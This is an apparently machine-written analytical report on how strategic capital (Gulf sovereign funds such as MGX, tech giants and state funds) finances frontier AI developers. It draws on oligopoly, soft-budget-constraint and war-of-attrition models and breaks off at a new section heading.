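# Strategic money in frontier AI: sovereign funds, tech giants' cash flows and national champions

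## What frontier AI costs and who pays for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies train these models, and some of their money comes from owners who want more than a financial return. These owners are sovereign funds (state-owned or state-controlled investment vehicles), governments, and technology companies with profits from other businesses. One example is Abu Dhabi's MGX, launched in 2024 by the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42. The United Arab Emirates' national security adviser chairs it. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns parts of three rivals: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since merged with SpaceX.

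Any investor might spread its bets this way. MGX has gained about $20 billion on paper from Anthropic alone, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), but it is unclear what difference its money made. Perhaps all three companies would have found other backers, and MGX only collected gains that another investor would have had. Or perhaps one of them had raised nearly all that ordinary investors would give, and MGX kept it in the race. The two cases look much the same from outside.

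### Terms

In this report, a *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models and whose best model is at most about a year behind the leading one. Anthropic qualifies, but a firm that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude does not, however much it earns. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines frontier AI more narrowly as only the most capable models of the moment. This report uses a wider definition to include the developers just behind the leaders, whose survival is most in doubt.

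*Return-bound capital* is money whose provider stops paying when the expected financial return no longer covers the risk. One such provider is T. Rowe Price, which manages other people's savings and invested in OpenAI in November 2026. *Strategic capital* is money whose provider also values something other than the financial return. Google owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Google can therefore accept a poorer return on its shares than T. Rowe Price could. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a separate class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Strategic capital does not necessarily earn less, since the term describes only what the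 owner wants.

A developer *exits* when it stops competing at the frontier, whether through closure, sale, merger or a decision to stop training leading models. A company that still sells its chatbot but runs it on a rival's model has exited. xAI's merger with SpaceX was not an exit, because the merged company kept training its own models. A *marginal developer* is one that remains at the frontier only because of strategic capital, such as a company whose government pays for its next model after its investors decline to fund it.

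### What a developer pays for

The largest cost is computing power, or compute, which includes chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The running cost includes electricity, so the owner spends nearly all the money before serving any customers.

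Much of what this money buys also wears out fast. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went into data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Companies building at this scale must therefore replace most of what they buy within a decade.

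Developers without their own data centres rent computing capacity, which spreads the cost over time but does not make it optional. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due by 2030. Anthropic owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

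Staff are the second-largest expense for AI developers, far behind compute, despite the high salaries reported in the news. Epoch AI broke down 2025 expenses for Anthropic over the full year, and for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over nine and six months respectively. Compute made up about 70% of the total at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. Staff made up 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, but Epoch could not separate Anthropic's staff pay from its other costs. The Chinese figures come from listing documents and are more reliable than Anthropic's, which rest on press reports of the company's own projections. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue, MiniMax six times and Z.ai more than eleven times.

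The small share of compute that goes to customers matters most for competition, because a developer has to pay for the rest however many users it has. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took $2.4 billion of it, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion.

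Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch concludes that a competitor that learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Staying a few months behind may therefore be much cheaper than leading.

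### The scale in 2026, and whose money it is

Four companies do most of the building. Fitzgerald puts their planned capital spending for 2026, as of October, at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. That total covers more than frontier AI, because the same machines also run recommendation systems and serve outside cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is a better guide to the costs of a single developer.

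Private funding rounds have grown along with the cost of frontier AI. In the biggest rounds of 2026, xAI raised $20 billion in January, Anthropic $30 billion in February, OpenAI $122 billion in March, and Anthropic another $65 billion in May. MGX took part in all four, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AI companies had raised $416.6 billion by July, nearly double the total for 2025, according to Dealroom data cited by NDTV. OpenAI's $122 billion is only slightly more than the cost of building three one-gigawatt data centres.

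Much of this money comes from the developers' own suppliers. In February Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Google have together invested about $41 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $35 billion more if certain conditions are met. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell models that compete with Claude.

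Lenders come in by a side door. In one type of deal that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose borrows, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom stands behind the debt; the first such deal raised $35 billion. Customers pay a growing share too, though in August Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) still put the largest developers' building plans substantially beyond their current profits. (Epoch nonetheless thought that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to hold back growth in compute.)

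Epoch placed five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI arm, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The last two need no funding rounds because their parent companies fund them. None of the five relies solely on capital that has to earn a financial return, but this does not show that any of them would have left the frontier without strategic money.

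### How investors should thin the field

A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise money every year or so. Each time, investors compare its models, sales growth and losses with those of its rivals. If they prefer a rival, they offer less per share, invest a smaller amount or don't invest at all. A developer that can't raise a new round can't order the next generation of chips, so its next model falls behind, customers leave and the following round is even harder to raise. Eventually it closes, sells itself or stops training leading models, without a regulator having to choose which developer fails. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how small the margin for error can be, saying that a company that buys compute for tenfold annual growth goes bankrupt if it gets fivefold growth.

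Investors showed mild discipline in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the reduction to a fall in AI shares and worry about spending on data centres. Two weeks after OpenAI received the first part of that money, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. So investors distinguished between the two companies. But OpenAI's reduced valuation was still 47% higher than in March, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates had joined the round. Such discipline changes the terms on which a developer gets money, but it must become much stronger before any developer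 exits.

Fixed costs, which a firm pays whatever its sales, are the reason to expect a few survivors rather than ten or twenty. In Cournot's model, the standard textbook account of competition among a few firms, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. If the firms are identical and the demand curve is a straight line, each of *N* firms earns *S*/(*N* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *S* measures the size of the market. Investors who need a return will support a firm only if these earnings at least cover its fixed cost, *F*.

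In a hypothetical example where *S* is $360 billion a year, a single firm would earn $90 billion, two would earn $40 billion each, three $22.5 billion, four $14.4 billion and five $10 billion. Five firms could stay at the frontier if a place there cost each of them $10 billion a year, but only two could if it cost $40 billion.

Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. The market must grow as fast as spending to support the same number of firms. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute spending, rising fourteenfold in the year to the first half of 2026, which may be why rising costs have yet to squeeze the leaders. A bigger market may not support more firms, though, because developers may respond by spending more on better models to win customers. Cheap imitation tends to make room for more firms, since it lowers the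 cost of staying within a year of the leader.

### Two questions

Suppose a place at the frontier costs $40 billion a year, two firms are competing, and a government promises to keep a third in business. With three firms, each earns $22.5 billion, so the government has to provide $17.5 billion a year. The other two make the same loss without support, and one of them leaves. The protected firm then earns $40 billion, breaks even and needs no more help, so the government has changed which firms survive but not how many.

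Real developers sell different products, and some investors will keep funding a developer through bad years, so the swap would seldom be this exact. Still, the example shows why finding a developer that strategic capital has rescued is not enough to show that such capital raises the number of frontier developers. Whether it does is the first question, and the answer could differ among the four kinds of owner that provide it.

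| Kind of strategic capital | Where the money comes from | What the owner may want besides a return |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf sovereign funds | State wealth, largely from oil and gas; in MGX's case also outside investors | Data centres at home, access to computing power, ties with the United States |
| Tech giants (large technology companies that can pay for AI from other profits) | Advertising, software, online retail, cloud services | Customers for their clouds and chips, protection of older businesses |
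| Chinese state funds | Central and local government | A domestic supply of AI |
| Governments with a national champion (a company they support because they want a domestic supplier) | Public investment banks, grants, state contracts | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |

The second question is whether having more developers, or easier money, makes developers less careful. Having fewer developers is not obviously safer. CNAS warns that a government may lose its hold over a provider that has become too big to fail, but also that a fragmented market makes it harder to coordinate on safety practices. Easier money could matter even if the number of developers never changes. A developer that can count on its owner for funding has less reason to rush a model out before the next funding round, but perhaps also less reason to fear the consequences of a bad release.

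## How a developer that loses money can stay in the race

A developer that spends more than it earns can survive as long as someone agrees to fund it for another year. In making that decision, an investor should ignore money already spent, because stopping would not recover it, and compare the cost of another year with what it might bring in. An investor with strategic aims can count progress toward those aims as well as financial returns.

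### The exit condition

Let *C* be what the investor must pay to keep the developer at the frontier for another year. Let *V* be the expected financial value of paying: what the investor's stake should earn if the developer carries on, minus whatever the investor could recover by stopping now, with an allowance for risk and delay. Let *B* be the strategic value, meaning the most the investor would pay for whatever else it gains, such as a domestic supplier of AI or a large customer for its data centres. The investor pays for another year if

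*V* + *B* > *C*.

For return-bound capital, *B* is zero. A developer exits when no investor, or group of investors, meets the condition.

Suppose each further year costs $10 billion, and *V* is $15 billion now but falls by $2 billion a year because the developer is slipping behind. A return-bound investor pays for three years, while *V* is 15, 13 and 11, and stops when it reaches 9. An investor with a strategic value of $4 billion pays for two more years, because 9 + 4 and 7 + 4 both exceed 10, and stops when *V* reaches 5.

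The delay shrinks if costs rise. If each year cost $2 billion more than the last, the same $4 billion would buy one extra year instead of two. Frontier costs have grown severalfold each year, so a fixed strategic value may matter a great deal at first and hardly at all a few years later. A government that would pay $4 billion a year for a domestic developer can be decisive when a place at the frontier costs $10 billion, but probably not when it costs $100 billion.

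Strategic investors also need to cover only the gap between *V* and *C*. If a year costs $10 billion and return-bound investors think it is worth $9 billion, a strategic investor can bring them in by absorbing the expected $1 billion loss, for instance by overpaying for the shares it buys or guaranteeing a loan. Even a small strategic stake may therefore keep a developer in the race.

*B* can also be negative. A state might order its fund to pull out of a profitable foreign developer after a diplomatic quarrel, in which case strategic money would leave before money that has to earn a return.

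### Expecting someone else to pay

The exit condition takes the developer's prospects as given, but a developer that feels sure of its funding may run itself differently. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in socialist economies, where loss-making firms rarely faced bankruptcy. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) summarises his account, in which firms realised that the state would cover their losses and stopped paying much attention to profit. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*, meaning that a firm expects someone to cover its losses and so doesn't have to live within its income. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reports that economists now apply the idea to market economies too.

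A developer's budget constraint depends more on whether it expects a rescue than on whether it has received money. A developer that receives $5 billion and believes the grant is final still has to cover its costs from its income and the grant. Another developer may receive nothing this year and have a softer constraint, because it believes its government would step in if it ran short. Counting subsidies will miss the second developer.

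Most explanations of soft budget constraints have been political, for example that governments want to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin offered an economic explanation, in which a funder that cares only about profit ends up paying for projects it regrets starting.

### Paying a second time for a weak project

In their model, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is good or weak, but the funder can't tell at the start. A good project takes one period and a weak one takes two. Each period costs one unit of capital, and a project returns nothing until it is complete. If the project is unfinished after the first period, the funder learns that it is weak. By then the funder has already spent the first unit, so it will provide the second if the completed project will return more than one unit, even though it loses money overall if the return is below two.

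A developer's first large training run might disappoint, leaving it in need of a second before it has a product that sells. If each run costs $10 billion and the project returns $12 billion, the project costs $20 billion in total and loses $8 billion. Whether the developer gets funding for the second run depends on the investor.

An investor who can refuse a second payment never ends up funding a weak project. The investor can't recognise a weak project in advance, but the founders can, and they know that the money will stop after the first $10 billion. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, an entrepreneur whose project ends early is worse off than one who never began, so founders with weak projects don't ask for money. As Dewatripont and Maskin point out, the threat to stop funding deters nobody if founders gain from even one funded year. That could easily be the case in AI, where a founder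 may leave a failed company for a well-paid job at a rival.

An investor that cannot refuse makes the second payment, because spending the remaining $10 billion brings in $12 billion. It then loses $8 billion rather than the $10 billion it would lose by stopping. Founders with weak projects foresee this and apply. The investor may still be right to fund everyone. If good projects return $15 billion and four in five projects are good, it earns an average of $2.4 billion per project. But it would prefer to be able to refuse, because then only founders with good projects would apply, and it would earn $5 billion on each.

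An investor who places a strategic value of $9 billion on the completed project starts it knowingly, because $12 billion plus $9 billion is $21 billion, more than the full cost of $20 billion.

The last two investors both pay $20 billion for something that returns $12 billion, but only the investor who cannot refuse has made a mistake, which better information at the start would have prevented. The strategic investor has all the information it needs and would do the same again. Once the first $10 billion is spent, this trapped investor makes the second payment only if it expects the project to return more than $10 billion, whereas the strategic investor pays for any return above $1 billion. If the developer's chips would sell for $3 billion on the open market, the trapped investor sells them, because finishing would gain it only $2 billion. The strategic investor would gain $11 billion by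 finishing, so it continues.

An investor can't rely on a promise to refuse a second payment, because both sides would want to break it once the first payment was gone. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest spreading the capital among several funders instead. If the first funder has only one unit of capital, a second must supply the rest and will want a share of the proceeds. The first funder then has less to gain from supervising the project, so it supervises less, and the expected return falls from $12 billion to, say, $9 billion. At that return nobody wants to make the second payment, and founders know it. Having more parties involved may be enough to produce the same effect, because it makes a rescue harder to agree.

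An investor with a lot of spare cash is therefore the most likely to fall into the trap. A sovereign fund or a tech giant fits that description even if it wants only profit. Dewatripont and Maskin blame soft budget constraints in planned economies on a central funder that has too much cash available because it can print money. Spare cash and a strategic motive are thus separate reasons why a developer might survive, and an owner can have both. In the same model, a funder that counted the benefits to society as well as its own profit would make the second payment even more readily, much like an investor with a positive *B*.

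### Spare cash and founder control

A developer inside a profitable company can fund its next model without outside investors if its parent's managers agree. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that such managers may be poor judges of when to stop. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company has funded every project expected to return more than the cost of capital, the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would do best to receive this cash, but managers would often rather keep it, because a larger company gives them more power, higher pay and more senior posts to offer their staff. So they invest it in projects that return less than the cost of capital.

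Paying for projects internally also spares managers the verdict that outside investors give through the price they offer for new shares.

Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 largest companies in one survey. Demand had fallen by then and the industry needed to shrink, but it kept spending heavily on exploration. Each dollar of this spending was estimated to be worth somewhere from under 60 cents to 90 cents. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. Oil managers also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired an office-equipment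 maker.

The comparison with AI is limited because oil had too much capacity and falling demand, whereas demand for AI is growing fast and a tech giant's spending on models may yet earn more than its cost of capital. If it does, the money was never free cash flow in Jensen's sense. His argument shows how a parent could keep funding a losing developer, but not that any parent is doing so. It also complicates the exit condition, because *B* might go to the company, as when its own model protects its search engine, or only to managers who enjoy running an AI laboratory. Shareholders would want the company to pay for the first benefit but not the second.

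Debt and the threat of a takeover can both force managers to return the cash. Debt commits them to regular payments, and lenders can take the company to court if it misses them. Under takeover pressure, the oil companies Phillips and Unocal cut their spending and bought back shares. A founder who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, doesn't have to worry about a hostile takeover or losing his job in a shareholder vote. A founder with 60% of the votes and 15% of the shares would keep full control of the decision but bear only $1.5 billion of a $10 billion loss.

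### Outlasting a rival

An investor may have good financial reasons to fund losses if it expects a competitor to leave. Economists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. As Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti describe it, each player decides at every moment whether to hold on or concede, and whoever concedes leaves the prize to the other.

In the earlier Cournot example, each firm earns $22.5 billion a year before fixed costs if three compete, and $40 billion if only two do. If staying at the frontier costs each firm $30 billion a year, all three lose $7.5 billion a year, but once one leaves, the other two each make $10 billion. A return-bound investor that expects a rival to give up within two years would risk $15 billion for a profit of $10 billion a year afterwards. It could reasonably fund those losses, so heavy losses alone don't show that a developer depends on strategic money.

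*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models when two competing firms leave a market if each knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more each firm suspects that the rival's costs are low, and the less it expects to gain by waiting. A firm with high costs loses the most in a long contest, so it should tend to give up first. *War of Attrition*, a laboratory experiment, tested this kind of contest 3,800 times. Exit tended to be efficient, and its timing was reasonably close to the model's predictions.

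Strategic money can upset this selection. Suppose an owner values its developer's presence at $8 billion a year. That more than covers the annual loss of $7.5 billion, so the owner can hold out indefinitely. If the other two firms know this, they gain nothing by waiting for it to leave, and one of them will have to go. If they don't know, they may assume it stays because its costs are low, and one of them may give up anyway. Two firms remain in either case, but the one that left may have had lower costs than the one with the backer.

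A better-funded firm can try to drive out a rival by getting the rival's investors to stop funding it. Investors often commit to end funding after poor results because this makes managers work harder. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, argued that the commitment also gives competitors a way to get rid of the firm, by making its results poor. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, explain how this could work. A competitor cuts its prices, the target's profits fall, and the target's funders can't tell whether the price cut or bad management is to blame. They also can't write an enforceable contract that promises more money only if there is a price cut. Lending to the target has become riskier, so they withdraw.

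A tech giant could drive an independent developer out of the market by selling its own models below cost until the developer's investors stopped funding it. This would work poorly against a developer whose backer keeps funding it after a bad year, and a rival that knows this has less reason to try. For this reason, Bolton and Scharfstein found that even investors who want only a return should sometimes make funding less conditional on performance, although managers then have less reason to perform well. Lenient funding can therefore be a sensible defence against such rivals as well as a sign of strategic motives.

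Some economists doubt that having more money wins such contests. In 1958 John McGee argued that capital markets would fund any efficient firm attacked in a price war, and that a large attacker would lose more than its target because it sells more at the low price. Bolton and colleagues reply that McGee wrongly assumed investors could tell which firms were efficient.

John Lott reasoned that a firm's threat to endure losses is believable only if its managers have an incentive to sacrifice profit and shareholders can't easily remove them. He examined 85 firms that rivals had sued for predatory pricing, and found that their managers were no more secure than others and had pay tied more closely to short-term profit. Sappington and Sidak, in *Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators?*, judge these results suggestive but not definitive, partly because firms could commit to a price war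 in other ways. They find Lott more persuasive in arguing that state-owned firms are likely predators. Both of his conditions also hold at a company whose founder controls the votes and cares more about leading in AI than about this year's profit, though probably few of the firms in his sample had such a founder.

### How strategic money could drive developers out

So far strategic money has kept its recipient in the race, sometimes at a rival's expense. It could also reduce the number of developers.

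Strategic money may go to the leading developers. An owner that wants access to the best models has little use for the fifth-best, and a cloud company gains most from the developer that will rent the most computers. Extra money lets a leader train better models and win customers from the developers behind it. This lowers those developers' *V*, and their investors may then stop funding them. The effect is weaker if they can imitate the leader's models cheaply.

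Strategic money may also raise the price of chips and staff for every developer. Suppose another year costs $10 billion, and investors in four developers put its financial value at $20 billion, $14 billion, $11 billion and $9 billion. If investors consider only financial returns, three developers stay. If a government adds funding because it places a strategic value of $4 billion on the weakest, all four stay. But if the fourth developer's chip orders push the cost of a year up to $12 billion, the third developer's investors stop funding it. The race then still has three developers, but the weakest has displaced a stronger one.

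The result is worse if the strategic money goes to the leader and pays for a much larger order. If that raised the cost of staying in the race to $15 billion a year, only the leader's investors would keep funding their developer, and the number of developers in the race would fall from three to one.

Whether this crowding-out happens depends on how fast suppliers can expand. If chipmakers can meet the extra orders at the same price, no developer has to drop out. Over several years, the orders might pay for new factories and power plants that make computing cheaper. But in the short run, factories are full and grid connections are slow, so extra money mostly raises bids for the same machines. Higher salaries would do less damage than higher chip prices, although a small developer could still fail if it lost a few key researchers to a richer rival.

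### Patient money that still wants a return

An investor that stays after others have left may simply be willing to wait longer for a return. A payment of $100 billion in ten years is worth about $25 billion today to an investor that requires 15% a year, but about $61 billion to one that requires 5%. If a stake offering that payment costs $40 billion, only the second investor would buy it, even though neither would gain anything besides the financial return.

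Dewatripont and Maskin added such cases to their model. Suppose a project also costs $10 billion twice but returns $35 billion, and halfway through, the funder can't tell it from a weak project that will return $12 billion. If half of all unfinished projects are of the better kind, the average one returns $23.5 billion for a total cost of $20 billion, so a funder that finances them all to completion makes a profit. But small funders that expect unfinished projects to be weak will stop them all. Capable entrepreneurs then choose quick projects with modest returns, which leaves only weak projects unfinished and confirms the funders' low opinion. An economy can settle into either pattern, and under the conditions Dewatripont and Maskin set out, the one with large funders is better for everyone.

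Frontier AI might be a slow project of this kind, though that is hard to know in advance. If it is, large, liquid owners would be correcting the short-sightedness of ordinary investors, and a developer they kept alive might repay them well. Patience can explain why an investor that never needs to sell accepts a somewhat lower return. But if it accepts 5% for a risk that others will take only at 15%, it probably wants something other than a financial return or has misjudged the risk.

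### Four tests

Outsiders can't observe *V* or *B*, but they can often see what an investor paid, when it paid and what else it received. The mechanisms above imply different answers to four questions.

| Test | Mechanism behind it | Result for return-bound money | Result for strategic money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price:** did it invest on the same terms as return-bound investors? | Outside investors reveal their opinion through the price they offer; internal funding avoids this check (Jensen) | The same terms, or better ones | Sometimes a higher price or weaker rights; no outside price if a parent company pays |
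| **Persistence:** did it pay more after they left? | A positive *B* moves the point of exit and helps a developer outlast rivals | No, unless it has a longer horizon or has fallen into the refinancing trap | Yes, while *V* + *B* exceeds *C* |
| **Purpose:** what else does the owner gain? | *B* itself | Nothing large enough to affect the decision | A definite gain, such as cloud sales or a domestic supplier |
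| **Limit:** has anything made it stop? | The trapped investor and the strategic investor stop at different points | Poor financial prospects | A lost purpose, an exhausted budget or a political decision |

The price test identifies only some strategic investors. An investor willing to overpay has no reason to if the developer will accept the market price, so it may buy on the same terms as a pension fund. Equal terms also don't show that the developer could have sold all its shares without the strategic buyer. A deal that combines shares with a contract for computing power may hide the real price, because a discount on the chips can make up for an expensive share.

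Persistence, meaning that a strategic owner keeps funding a developer after return-bound investors leave, is the closest test of who would leave, but it can be applied only once those investors have gone. While they are still eager to invest, we can only guess whether the strategic owner would stay. If they leave and the owner invests again, it may be patient, or it may be caught in the refinancing trap, spending more to rescue what it has already spent. Looking at new projects helps rule out the trap, because an investor that only wanted to rescue its earlier spending should finish the current model and then decline to fund another on the same poor terms.

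The benefit an owner seeks besides returns also has to be large enough to cover the developer's funding gap. Almost every large investor gets some side benefit, if only publicity. If return-bound investors value another year at $7 billion and it costs $10 billion, a side benefit worth $500 million won't keep the developer alive, but one worth $4 billion would. Cloud companies' benefits are relatively easy to estimate from their contracts, as long as one counts the profit on the sales and not the revenue. National capability has no market price, so the best guide to its value may be what the government has given up for it before.

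The limit test is informative only after a bad year, because an investor that keeps paying through a boom may be strategic or may never have had a reason to stop. If an investor does stop, the timing helps to show whether its money was strategic. Suppose a state fund keeps paying through two years of falling sales, then withdraws when the developer moves its research abroad. The fund left over the loss of a domestic developer rather than poor prospects, so its money was very likely strategic.

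## Gulf sovereign funds

Three Gulf states own stakes in American AI developers. The United Arab Emirates holds its stakes mainly through MGX, Qatar through the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Saudi Arabia through Humain, an AI company controlled by its Public Investment Fund (PIF). So far they have mostly bought shares that private investors also wanted. But all three governments want more from AI than financial returns and can wait a long time for a profit, so they seem well suited to rescue a developer that other investors have given up on.

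### Who controls the money

MGX is closely tied to the leadership of the Emirati state. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025), from the state news agency WAM, reports that Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology established it in March 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). MGX also invests other people's money, somewhat like a private asset manager. It closed its first fund at $49 billion in mid-2026 and plans to spend around $10 billion a year over the next few years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

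QIA is a more conventional sovereign fund. It invests Qatar's state wealth, and the government could draw on it to cover a budget deficit.

PIF, with a portfolio of $925 billion, is much larger than MGX. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF's board. The fund has founded about 100 companies, including an airline and Humain, which it founded in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops an Arabic-language model called ALLaM.

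In November 2026 the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, PIF announced on its website. According to the owners' joint statement, reported in Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, Aramco contributes about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, and PIF keeps 51%. Two state-controlled organisations agreed the price between themselves, so it isn't evidence of what a private investor would pay for Humain.

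The cash will also cover only a small part of what Humain plans to build. The company wants three gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, which would cost about $114 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. It therefore plans to sign customers first and use their contracts to attract lenders and outside shareholders, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). If it sticks to that plan, customers and lenders will limit how much it can build.

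### What they own

The National and Varghese report most of the MGX investments listed in the table below. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) covers the Qatari and Saudi stakes in xAI.

| Investor | Developer | Round and total size | Date | Role | Own amount, if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Round at a $300 billion valuation | 2025 | Investor | – |
| MGX | OpenAI | $122 billion | March 2026 | Co-lead | – |
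| MGX | Anthropic | Series G, $30 billion | February 2026 | Co-lead | – |
| MGX | Anthropic | Series H, $65 billion | May 2026 | Participant | – |
| MGX | Anthropic | Public offering, $81.3 billion | November 2026 | Buyer | – |
| MGX | xAI | Series E, $20 billion | January 2026 | Participant | – |
| Humain | xAI | Series E, $20 billion | Early 2026 | Participant | $3 billion |
| QIA | xAI | Series C | December 2024 | Investor | – |
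| QIA | Anthropic | Private funding | By June 2026 | Investor | – |

The Gulf's part was smaller than the totals imply. The four private rounds MGX joined in 2026 raised $237 billion. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026) cites figures from the consultancy Global SWF showing that state investors in the Middle East and North Africa invested $102 billion in the first nine months of the year, almost 30% of it in technology. Even if all of that technology money had gone into the four rounds, it would have made up only about an eighth of the total.

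Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion to OpenAI in February. If those commitments formed part of its $122 billion round, MGX and all the other investors together supplied about $12 billion.

Gulf money probably mattered most at xAI, where Humain alone put in 15% of the Series E round and MGX added an undisclosed amount.

### The price they paid

There is no sign that MGX overpaid when it co-led Anthropic's February round, which valued the company at $380 billion. *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026) reports that the other investors included D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ. MGX may have helped to negotiate the valuation, but these private firms, which need a return, accepted it too. Three months later, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion.

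Private investors could probably have replaced MGX in the public offering. Varghese's newspaper, citing Bloomberg, reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Replacing a co-lead in a private round would have been harder because fewer investors can put in that much money, though Anthropic could perhaps have attracted one by selling its shares at a slightly lower price.

The price of Humain's stake in xAI is harder to judge, even if Humain bought at the same valuation as everyone else, because the shares were only part of its dealings with xAI. The two companies had already agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity together and to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia, according to Verdict. Humain might have accepted expensive shares in exchange for good terms on the data centres, or worse terms in exchange for cheap shares.

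### What else the owners gain

The clearest benefit is computing capacity at home. G42, one of MGX's two founders, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually supply up to five gigawatts. Its partners include OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. The first large section, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster. Hancock reports that its first 200 megawatts were due before the end of 2026. Nvidia's first chips for the campus arrived in May.

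Both governments hope this will reduce their dependence on oil. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia aims for AI to make up 12% of its GDP by 2030, and the UAE aims for 40% by 2031. The UAE also has a diplomatic interest, since it signed an AI partnership with the United States in 2025 and MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. Ma argues in *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions* that the region's data centres are part of a state plan for national AI capacity and should not be seen as ordinary financial ventures.

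Ma is probably right about the data centres, but Gulf states wouldn't necessarily pay to keep a particular developer alive. The strategic value *B* in the exit condition is what the investor would lose if that developer left the frontier. If Anthropic failed, the UAE would still have its campus, its partnership with Washington and its shares in Anthropic's rivals. A country that wants good relations with the American AI industry can get them by investing in whichever companies are doing well. MGX holds stakes in three competitors, which makes each of them less important to its strategy.

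OpenAI is a partial exception because of its role in the Abu Dhabi campus, and xAI may be one because of its agreements with Humain. If either company failed, its investor would lose a partner as well as its shares. But the data centres could serve another developer, so losing the partner might mean some delay and a worse contract.

MGX's investment in Anthropic is easier to explain as a bet on the company's growth, perhaps combined with a wish to stay close to each leading developer, than as a way to get chips. Combs recounts that Anthropic defended strict American controls on chip exports in 2025, which makes it look like a poor choice for an investor that mainly wants chips.

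### Investors who expect their money back

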